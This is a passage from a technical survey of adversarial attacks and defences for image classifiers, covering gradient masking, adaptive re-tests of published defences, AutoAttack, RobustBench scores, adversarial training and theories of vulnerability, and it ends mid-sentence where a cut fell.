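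Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by 100 again before computing it. This restores the gradient without changing the order of the logits, so every label stays the same. The repaired attack made the distilled network assign a chosen wrong label to 96.4% of digits, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. The comparison slightly favours the ordinary network because the attack had been tuned for distilled ones, but it gives no evidence that distillation helped.

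### How gradients mislead an attacker

Distillation is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradient no longer points to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for gradient masking in nine ICLR 2018 defences published with claims of white-box robustness but no proof. Seven relied on it. Within the perturbation limits chosen by the defences' inventors, they broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They also identified three causes of gradient masking and a way for an attacker to get around each.

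**Shattered gradients** come from steps that have no useful gradient. Suppose a defence reduces bit depth by rounding each pixel to one of eight evenly spaced levels. Pixel values of 120 and 121 both round to 109, so the gradient is zero and the attacker sees no reason to change the pixel. But 128 rounds to 146, so raising the pixel from 120 to 128, which is within the usual budget of 8/255, raises the network's input by 37.

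The remedy is a differentiable stand-in, which Athalye and colleagues call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If $g$ is the rounding step and $f$ the classifier behind it, the attacker runs the real $g$ on the way forward. On the way back, the attacker pretends that $g$ left the image alone, which is nearly true:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step but good enough over many steps. Using the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes worked far worse or not at all, because the attack then targeted a different model.

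This remedy defeated bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, which discards fine image detail. The same set of defences included rebuilding images from patches of clean ones, and its best versions had kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the strongest to 0%. Saak filtering, which removes some components of an image before an ordinary network classifies it, is the same kind of defence.

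**Random gradients** come from defences that randomly alter the image or the network on every run. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the loss by 1 unit on average, but the randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. A single gradient has the right sign only 54% of the time, but averaging 100 gradients raises this to 84%. Attackers therefore average gradients at every step, using the same method, expectation over transformation, that makes patches work from many angles. One defence resized and padded each image at random, and its inventors had dismissed a stronger attack that covered more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging cut the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

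**Vanishing gradients** come from long chains of computation. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, about $10^{-30}$ of it reaches the image. Purification defences often have such chains because they use a generative model, trained on normal images, to clean the input before classification. PixelDefend searches near the input for the image to which its model assigns the highest probability. Its inventors reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but an attack that treated the whole search as leaving the image unchanged reduced this to 9%.

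Defense-GAN, a purifier for MNIST digits, replaces the input with the closest image that its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched over the generator's inputs instead of pixels and found that the generator can produce adversarial examples. A perfect purifier would leave these examples unchanged, but the actual purifier distorted them, so a practical attack only partially broke the defence, succeeding 45% of the time.

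More recent purifiers use diffusion models, which remove noise in many small steps. Talluri describes 2025 work by Kassis and colleagues, who found that earlier tests had computed gradients through those steps incorrectly and had sampled too few random runs. When they fixed both mistakes, the measured robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several runs.

When no stand-in is available, the attacker can drop gradients and use a query attack.

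### Detectors

Some defences try to detect adversarial examples and reject them. The detector usually checks for a quirk of known attacks, and an attacker who knows the quirk can avoid it.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested a detector that adds noise to an image and rejects it if the class scores shift too much. The detector's inventors had reported catching 71.4% of attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. It worked because PGD pushes an image to unusually high confidence, while the Carlini-Wagner attack stops close to the decision boundary, where noise easily flips the label. Normal images have neither property. Tramèr and colleagues therefore changed the input until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class, which gave it ordinary confidence and an ordinary distance from the boundary. Once they also averaged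 over the noise, the attack always fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of the altered images, although it does reject a few normal ones.

### Defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020 researchers had learned from such failures, and nearly all tested their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech, and broke or weakened every one. They selected the defences for variety rather than ease of attack, and reported all the results. The table gives six of these results, all on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget is about 8/255, except for the diverse ensemble, which was tested at 0.01.

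| Defence | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy after the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training: zeroes all but the strongest responses in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes: combines networks that each learn a different yes-or-no task | 57% | under 5% |
| Diverse ensemble: trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes | 48.4% | 0% |
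| ME-Net: deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 35% | 15% |
| Mixup inference: blends the input with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Class-by-class detectors, each trained on adversarial examples | 55% | 37% |

Most of the mistakes in the original tests were ordinary ones. The test of the diverse ensemble used only ten attack steps. Tripling the step size alone cut the ensemble's accuracy from 48% to 26%, and using 250 steps brought it to 10%. The error-correcting network computed a logarithm, an exponential and another logarithm in sequence, and the rounding errors ruined its gradients. The re-testers removed the unnecessary operations. The original test of Mixup inference averaged several failed attacks, when it should have averaged the gradients within one attack. The Mixup network scored 42.5% without its defence, so blending images had added almost nothing.

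Two of the defences left networks less robust than adversarial training alone. Adversarial training works only if the attack it trains against is strong, and these defences weakened that attack. ME-Net with adversarial training kept 32% accuracy under attack, while the same architecture with only adversarial training kept over 40%.

These attacks needed no new technology. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. They don't dismiss the underlying ideas, however. ME-Net's classifier, tested without its preprocessing, kept about 10% accuracy under attack, which is unusual for a network with no adversarial training.

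### AutoAttack

Designing an attack by hand for every defence takes a lot of work, which is a reason to have a standard minimum test. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks that need no tuning and counts a defence as failing on an image if any of them succeeds.

Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They start with steps of twice the budget and halve them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when progress has stopped. One uses the cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio,

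$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the correct class's logit and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 9, 6 and 4 and the first is correct, the ratio is −3/5. If a network multiplies them all by 100, it is still −3/5, so the trick that protected distilled networks has no effect. AutoAttack aims a variant of this loss at up to nine wrong classes in turn. The remaining two attacks are FAB, the successor to DeepFool, and the random search Square, which makes up to 5,000 queries.

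Croce and Hein ran this suite on 49 models with non-randomised defences. In 48 cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. In the remaining case, accuracy was 0.03 points higher than reported, and the original evaluation had used 180 restarts. In nine further tests of randomised defences, accuracy was always lower than reported, by more than 10 points in seven tests.

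The variety of attacks matters a good deal. On one CIFAR-10 model with 93.5% clean accuracy, the cross-entropy version of the attack left accuracy at 89.5%, while the DLR version reduced it to zero. With the cross-entropy version alone, the defence would have looked nearly perfect. A standard suite has limits too. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network to 18.5%, whereas Tramèr and colleagues' purpose-built attack had reached 0.16% on a network of the same kind. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

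### Warning signs of masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if the gradients are sound. Re-testers have since met most of them in practice.

- **A query or transfer attack beats a white-box attack.** The white-box attacker knows more and should do at least as well. On the k-winners-take-all network, Square left 20.4% accuracy and the better of the two PGD versions left 32.3%.
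- **One large step beats many small ones.** The iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- **Random changes find adversarial examples that gradients miss.** On one MNIST defence, a few thousand random tries per digit brought accuracy below 50%.
- **An attack with no real limit still fails.** The error-correcting network kept nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture a uniform grey.
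- **A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.** Every change that a small budget permits is also available under a larger one.

These signs reveal bad tests, but a test can be bad without showing any of them. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning in the published results for the noise-based detector that they later defeated completely.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The re-test most relevant to interpretability examined the defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, which says that a model will be hard to fool if the changes that fool it usually make sense to a person. They built a network to support this hypothesis.

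The network receives each image at four resolutions at once, from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, the intermediate layers still mostly respond as if to a dog. So they attached a small classifier to each of several layers and combined the scores with a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from that class's scores. Each class's final score is its third-highest remaining score (in the released code), so a single overconfident layer can't decide the outcome.

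Against AutoAttack at 8/255, they reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. These figures rivalled or beat those of the best adversarially trained networks, without using adversarial training. When they changed images to raise the score for a class, the changes looked like that class to a person. This seemed to be good evidence against gradient masking, since the gradients evidently pointed towards meaningful changes.

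In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the network with the released code and first checked whether the original attack was reliable. They altered the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example within reach, but the attack found one only 60% of the time. A plot of the loss around an image showed tall spikes, most of which disappeared when they held the randomness fixed.

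They then built a stronger attack in stages. In the stage that helped most, they computed the changes to each image on a copy of the network and then tested them on the original. The copy took a plain average of the layers' scores instead of using CrossMax, which had been masking the gradient. The figures below are for 100 test images, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
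|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Better of two separately built attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The re-test didn't cover the versions with adversarial training or the larger models behind the 72% figure, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released. But the re-tested network had readable gradients and kept only about 11% of its answers on CIFAR-10 under attack, which makes it a counterexample to the hypothesis as stated. ME-Net is another, since its classifier also had highly interpretable gradients. Zhang and colleagues accept that many robust models have readable gradients, but deny that readable gradients imply robustness.

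The first version of this re-test had a bug of its own, which Fort found. It ran several attacks in a row and measured each change from the previous result instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the permitted budget. For the corrected version, the team saved the altered images to disk and used a separate program to check them against the originals, a precaution that would suit any robustness test.

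### Automating the re-test

*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents can break published defences by themselves. The agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the perturbation budget. A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research code and 24 from a self-study course, in which published defences were rewritten to be easy to analyse.

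*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of the teaching versions of defences and 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% and 13%. These results are for models from 2025 and earlier, so they are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

In the March 2025 preprint, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) recorded how far each agent got. The best agent on real code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form and made 22 of them differentiable. It carried out a working FGSM attack on 13 and PGD on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version lacks. Most of the surviving defences therefore survived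 because their code was awkward to work with. An unusual network with custom software could appear robust in an automated test for the same reason.

### A checklist for comparisons

A claim that an interpretable or feedforward-designed network resists attack better than an ordinary one deserves more weight the more of these conditions it meets:

- The researchers computed attacks on each network separately, with white-box access, and didn't just transfer them from the ordinary one.
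- The attack covered the whole system, including any preprocessing, with a stand-in for steps that have no useful gradient.
- The attack followed the slope of the function that the network computes, not a training signal such as the random-weight one in feedback alignment.
- If the network or its preprocessing is random, the attack averaged over the randomness at every step.
- A query attack did no better than the white-box attack.
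- Accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew, and extra steps, restarts or a different loss hardly changed the result at the stated budget.
- Both networks faced the same norm, budget and test images, and had similar clean accuracy.
- Someone other than the inventor has attacked the network, or could do so with the published code and weights.

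## Benchmark scores for adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training has remained effective under the kind of re-testing that broke most other defences, so an interpretable or feedforward-designed network has to beat its scores. When an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8/255, the best adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 labels about 75% of test images correctly, while an ordinary network labels none correctly.

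### Training against an attacker

In adversarial training, the training program attacks the network at every step and trains it on the results. Mądry and colleagues framed this as two nested problems, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write as

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big),$$

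where θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem. The outer minimum is ordinary training, applied to the attacked images.

For each batch of $m$ images, the program first finds a change $\delta_i$ for every image by running a few steps of PGD from a random start, with the weights fixed. It then holds the changes fixed and moves the weights against the gradient, with a step size $\eta$:

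$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i), y_i\big)$$

Adversarial training has to recompute the attack for each new batch, because changes that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. With ten PGD steps, each weight update takes eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. Wang, Li and colleagues cite estimates that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

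Training against a single-step attack can make robustness scores misleading. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet and found that it made networks robust to single-step attacks. But some networks then classified adversarial images more accurately than clean ones. The attack uses the correct label to compute the change to the image, and the networks had learned to recognise the label from the pattern of the change.

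### TRADES

An image can count against robust accuracy because the network mislabels it even without an attack, or because the network labels it correctly but a permitted change pushes it over the decision boundary. TRADES, a method from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), gives each kind of error its own term:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[ L\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_i + \delta_i)\big) \Big]$$

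Here $p_\theta$ is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much two such lists differ. The first term depends only on the clean image. The second is zero if the attack can't change the probabilities, even when the label is wrong.

Suppose a two-class network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a clean cat picture and 0.6 under attack. The first term is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. With β = 1 the total loss is 0.33, and with β = 6 it is 1.46, nearly all of it from the divergence. A high β therefore gives stable outputs more weight in training than correct labels on clean images.

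The best β for TRADES depends on the network. Earlier work found β = 5 best for convolutional networks. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied β on a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and computes how much each patch should draw on the others. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, while robust accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%. Gradient masking can occur with TRADES too. Talluri cites 2025 work by Li and colleagues, who found that some combinations of β, batch size and learning rate cause it.

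### From 44% to 71% on CIFAR-10

Most published scores appear on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on every entry. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues accept only defences with generally non-zero gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop inside the model, since defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder. They also invite outsiders to attack the entries, and they record the lowest robust accuracy anyone has reached.

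The starting point is Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network, published in 2018, which had 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. Much of the later progress came from extra training images. The four RobustBench entries below all use WideResNet-70-16, a convolutional network with 70 layers and 16 times the usual number of filters per layer.

| Images added to the CIFAR-10 training set | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
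|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The training recipes differ in other ways too, so the images don't account for the whole rise. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) has the easiest result to interpret because it used nearly the same recipe as the entry with 1 million images but took its images from a newer diffusion model. People couldn't see any difference between the two generators' images.

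Synthetic images help because a network can memorise 50,000 training images and the attacks on them without becoming robust on new images. Wu, Song and colleagues trained a mid-sized vision transformer with and without synthetic images. It kept 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack when trained on CIFAR-10 images alone, and 73.8% when trained with nine synthetic images for every real one. Clean accuracy also rose from 77.2% to 94.4%.

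In a 2021 set of RobustBench entries trained with the same 100 million synthetic images, robust accuracy rose with network size, from 58.50% for an 18-layer network to 63.38% for WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for WideResNet-70-16.

Weight averaging takes less computation and improves accuracy less. The program keeps a second copy of the weights and, after each update, moves it a small part of the way (typically 0.5%) towards the current ones. This smooths out the jumps between recent updates, and the copy becomes the final network. In one pair of RobustBench entries, one with averaging and one without, averaging raised robust accuracy from 61.56% to 62.54% and clean accuracy from 90.56% to 91.23%.

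### Current scores

| Dataset and budget | Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2, a vision transformer | 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, first on RobustBench | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | n/a | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, first on RobustBench | 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% |
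| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | n/a | 76.52% | 0.00% |

The RobustBench figures are from spring 2026, and the ViT-L/2 result is from Wu, Song and colleagues. The two datasets' scores aren't directly comparable because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and its perturbation budget is half as large.

Much higher ImageNet scores exist outside the leaderboard. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters on about a billion captioned web images and reached 71.0% at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. In October 2025, Wu, Huang and colleagues reported 71.54% under AutoAttack in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, which is slightly higher if they used the same budget.

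MeanSparse, which adds a step to a finished robust network to remove small variations in its features, has a higher reported CIFAR-10 score of 75.28% under AutoAttack. An adaptive attack that used a differentiable stand-in for the added step cut this to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the same network without MeanSparse. ViT-L/2 has no such step, so its score is less likely to fall for that reason.

A robust accuracy of 75% is an unfair standard for most interpretable and feedforward-designed networks, because they are much smaller than the networks that reach it and train only on the original images. An 18-layer network trained only on those images reaches 52.48% robust accuracy on RobustBench, with 85.71% clean accuracy. Without extra data, the best robust accuracy for a network of any size is about 58%. An interpretable or feedforward-designed network that beat 52% against an attack designed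 for it, with similar clean accuracy, would be notable.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually compare them with other robust networks, which hides how much clean accuracy they lose to adversarial training. In *VanillaBench* (July 2026), Bunzel calculated this difference for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench by subtracting an ordinary ("vanilla") model's clean accuracy from the robust model's. Bunzel took the ordinary scores from public leaderboards and, for a closer comparison, used published accuracies for the same architectures without adversarial training.

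| Benchmark | Robust models | Average gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap of ten most robust models to best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −21.2 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −13.1 |

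The average robust CIFAR-10 model mislabels about 12.5% of clean images, more than twice the rate of its ordinary counterpart, which mislabels about 5%. That is a gap of 7.6 percentage points. The largest gap, 54.8 percentage points, is for a small network trained so that its robustness can be proved.

The column for matching architectures is the most useful because it comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, but it is also the least exact. For 94 of the 184 matches, nobody had published an ordinary score for the architecture, so Bunzel used a related architecture, such as WideResNet-40-8 for WideResNet-70-16. With exact matches only, the gaps are 7.9, 4.0, 14.0 and 8.5 points. These gaps may understate how much adversarial training lowers scores, since many robust models also trained on synthetic images that the ordinary ones lacked.

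The loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness has shrunk over time, at least on CIFAR-10. ViT-L/2, which is too recent for Bunzel's data, is more accurate on clean images than RobustBench's ordinary WideResNet-28-10, though still 3.7 points less accurate than the best ordinary model. Low clean accuracy in a new design therefore can't be explained as an unavoidable result of robustness.

### How far more compute can go

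Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted curves that predict robust accuracy from network size and the amount of training data. They used the curves to choose the best network for a given amount of computation. The previous CIFAR-10 leader had 267 million parameters. For the same amount of training computation, they chose a network with 79 million, which scored 71.59%, about a point more. With more computation, the same approach produced a network that scored 73.71% and still ranks first on RobustBench.

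Extrapolating their curves also gives a maximum robust accuracy of about 90% on CIFAR-10, regardless of training compute. In a small test, people scored no higher than about 90% on the attacked images, because some changes within the 8/255 budget alter what a 32 × 32 picture appears to show. If that is right, perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 isn't a sensible goal.

Wu, Song and colleagues' results suggest that even 90% robust accuracy is a long way off. Training ViT-L/2 for 10,000 passes instead of 2,000 raised its robust accuracy from 72.17% to 74.97%. If every further fivefold increase added the same 2.8 points, reaching 90% would take more than 5,000 times as much training as the 10,000-pass run, and such gains usually shrink. More efficient training helps a little. Wang, Li and colleagues did most of their training on images with half the width and height, which cut computation by 75%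 but lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 points in a test on a smaller model.

Scaling up ordinary training is a poor substitute for adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models with black-box attacks and found that robustness rose only logarithmically with data and model size.

### Which architectures appear

Wide convolutional networks hold most of the top places on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Its ImageNet leaderboard includes both transformers, such as Swin, and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports robust accuracy of 62.3% for Swin-L and 60.1% for ConvNeXt-L on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. Each model has about 197 million parameters.

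The training recipe can matter more than the type of network. A ViT-B transformer from 2022 has 34.40% robust accuracy on ImageNet, and a 2023 version has 54.66%. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), Singh, Croce and Hein, who trained the later version, credit changes to the training scheme and a small convolutional block that replaces the step that cuts the image into patches. Someone comparing an interpretable network with an ordinary one could easily mistake a 20-point difference due to the recipe for an effect of the design.

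RobustBench lists no prototype classifier, concept bottleneck model or feedforward-designed network. It ranks only models that somebody has submitted, and its entry rules exclude some designs, such as decision trees, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. The absence of these networks therefore doesn't show that they are weak. Kuo and colleagues' original network consists of filters, pooling and regressions, so it could probably qualify.

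The closest thing to an interpretable entry is an add-on to the leading networks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) replaces the last layer of several adversarially trained networks with one that measures the distance from an image's features to a typical point for each class. Wang reports that this made the networks more robust. But the new layer hides gradients from standard attacks, as Wang acknowledges, so the result depends on attacks computed through substitute models. The features still come from an ordinary, uninterpretable network.

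### Attacks outside the benchmark

Talluri cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. RobustBench's corrections to its scores are mostly small for plain adversarially trained networks and larger for models with unusual parts. The score of one model with a differential-equation block fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers used examples computed on the network it was built from.

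The choice of norm matters more. Training at 8/255 in the l-infinity norm prepares a network for small changes to every pixel, but an attacker with an l2 budget of 0.5 can change a single value by 16 times that much. Talluri describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick the most damaging attack for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing. Scale helps against attacks in norms that a network hasn't trained on. Wang, Li and colleagues' largest model, trained only for l-infinity attacks, beat the previous best models of that kind by about 14 points under l2 attacks and 13 points under l1 attacks, which limit the total size of the changes.

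Some natural changes to images hurt adversarially trained networks more than ordinary ones. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network labelled 74.4% correctly, and the three adversarially trained ones labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. However, adversarial training improves average accuracy across many kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10.

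Synthetic training images may also inflate the leading networks' robust accuracy. Pan, Tang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking RobustBench* that these images can have features that closely resemble those of the test images. Networks trained without synthetic images don't have this advantage, which is another reason to compare a small transparent design with the 52% network instead of the 75% one.

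## Theories of why classifiers are vulnerable

Adversarial training makes networks harder to fool, but it doesn't explain why ordinary networks are so easy to fool. If backpropagation creates the weakness, a network built without it should be safer. If the weakness comes from the number of pixels, the patterns in the data or the crowding of features inside a layer, a feedforward-designed network will probably have it too. *Towards unlocking the mystery of adversarial fragility of neural networks* (2024) describes several competing theories, with no consensus among researchers.

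### Linearity in high dimensions

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed the vulnerability to the near-linearity of deep networks, which lets thousands of tiny input changes add up, as they do in FGSM. If they are right, a simple, readable model has no advantage. This is consistent with the 99% error rate of their linear classifier for 3s and 7s on adversarial examples.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) showed that the distance between the average images of two classes limits how robust any linear classifier can be. The reason is easiest to see for a classifier $w^\top x + b$ that labels every image correctly, with two equally common classes whose average images are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. The l2 distance from an image to the decision boundary is $|w^\top x + b| / \|w\|$, and its average over all images is

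$$\frac{w^\top(\mu_1 - \mu_2)}{2\|w\|} \;\le\; \frac{\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|}{2}.$$

Averaging thousands of cat photographs gives a blur, and so does averaging thousands of dog photographs. If the two blurs differ by 0.01 in each of 3,072 values, the l2 distance between them is 0.55, and the average image is at most 0.28 from the boundary. RobustBench's l2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, a little less than twice that distance. No learning rule can raise this limit, because it depends only on the data.

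Quadratic classifiers, which also use products of pairs of pixels, have a different limit, which depends on how much the averages of those products differ between the classes. In many datasets, they differ far more than the average images do. The 2015 analysis therefore suggests that more flexible classifiers are harder to attack, which counts against the simplest transparent models. But a high limit doesn't make a network robust. Undefended deep networks are very flexible but score 0% on RobustBench.

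A network can be vulnerable to adversarial attacks before it is trained. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) studied networks with random weights. It found that the distance to the nearest adversarial example, relative to the input's magnitude, shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of values in the input. Attacks on random inputs to several architectures matched this. A typical ImageNet input has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the relative distance should be about seven times smaller. Backpropagation can't have caused the vulnerability of these networks, because they were never trained. The result doesn't apply directly to feedforward-designed networks, though, because their weights aren't random.

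Linearity can't fully explain why classifiers are vulnerable; what a network has learned must matter too. An adversarially trained network has as many inputs as an ordinary one and can have the same layers, yet the best adversarially trained networks withstand most attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255.

### Non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes the vulnerability to the data. Photographs contain patterns that predict the label well but make no sense to people, and tiny changes to the image can reverse them. Training a network only for accuracy doesn't discourage it from using these patterns.

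The definitions, which *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adapts, treat a feature as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number. Let the label $y$ be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

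If an attacker can shift any feature by 0.5, a feature that averages 2 for cats and −2 for dogs is robust, because it still averages 1.5 for cats and −1.5 for dogs after an attack. A feature that averages 0.3 for cats and −0.3 for dogs is useful but non-robust. It helps classify unaltered images, but an attack can change its averages to −0.2 for cats and 0.2 for dogs, which indicate the wrong classes.

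To test whether such features are useful, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took a photograph of, say, a dog and changed it slightly so that a trained network classified it as a cat. They labelled the altered photograph "cat", although a person would still see a dog. After doing this across the training set with other wrong classes, they trained a new network on the result and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. The new network classified these much better than chance. The objects a person could see in the training photographs did not match the labels, so the network must have learned about real cats from the perturbations.

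This is strong evidence that adversarial perturbations carry information about the classes they imitate, but weaker evidence about where that information comes from. The perturbations were computed on a trained network, and *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* treats a feature as a property of the classifier, a way of measuring the input. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain the same result differently, suggesting that an attack activates a mixture of the network's useful circuits and that a second network can learn from this mixture.

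If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the learning rule hardly matters, because any method that fits all the statistics that predict the label will also fit the non-robust ones. Kuo and colleagues' feedforward-designed network may discard some faint patterns before it uses any labels, because its filters keep the directions in which images vary most. But least-squares regression then weights the remaining components by how well they predict the label. If one of them is 0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, least squares can give it a weight of 50, and a change of 0.04 would then switch its contribution from cat to dog.

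In principle, the theory gives more reason to expect robustness from networks that are interpretable by construction. If non-robust features make no sense to people, a model restricted to features that do make sense would exclude them. However, most concept models aren't restricted in that way. A concept bottleneck model may base its decision on "wing color", but an ordinary convolutional network usually computes "wing color" from the pixels, and it can use any pattern that helps. The argument applies only if every step from the pixels to the decision is interpretable.

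### Superposition: three features in two dimensions

The third theory attributes adversarial vulnerability to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. The theory assumes that a layer represents each feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles, so if it represents a third feature, some of the directions must overlap.

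Suppose a layer stores "cat" as (1, 0), "dog" as (0, 1) and "wheel" as (−0.6, 0.8). To read a feature, the network multiplies the layer's activations $h$ by that feature's direction $v_j$. With $a_i$ as the amount of feature $i$ in the image, the reading is

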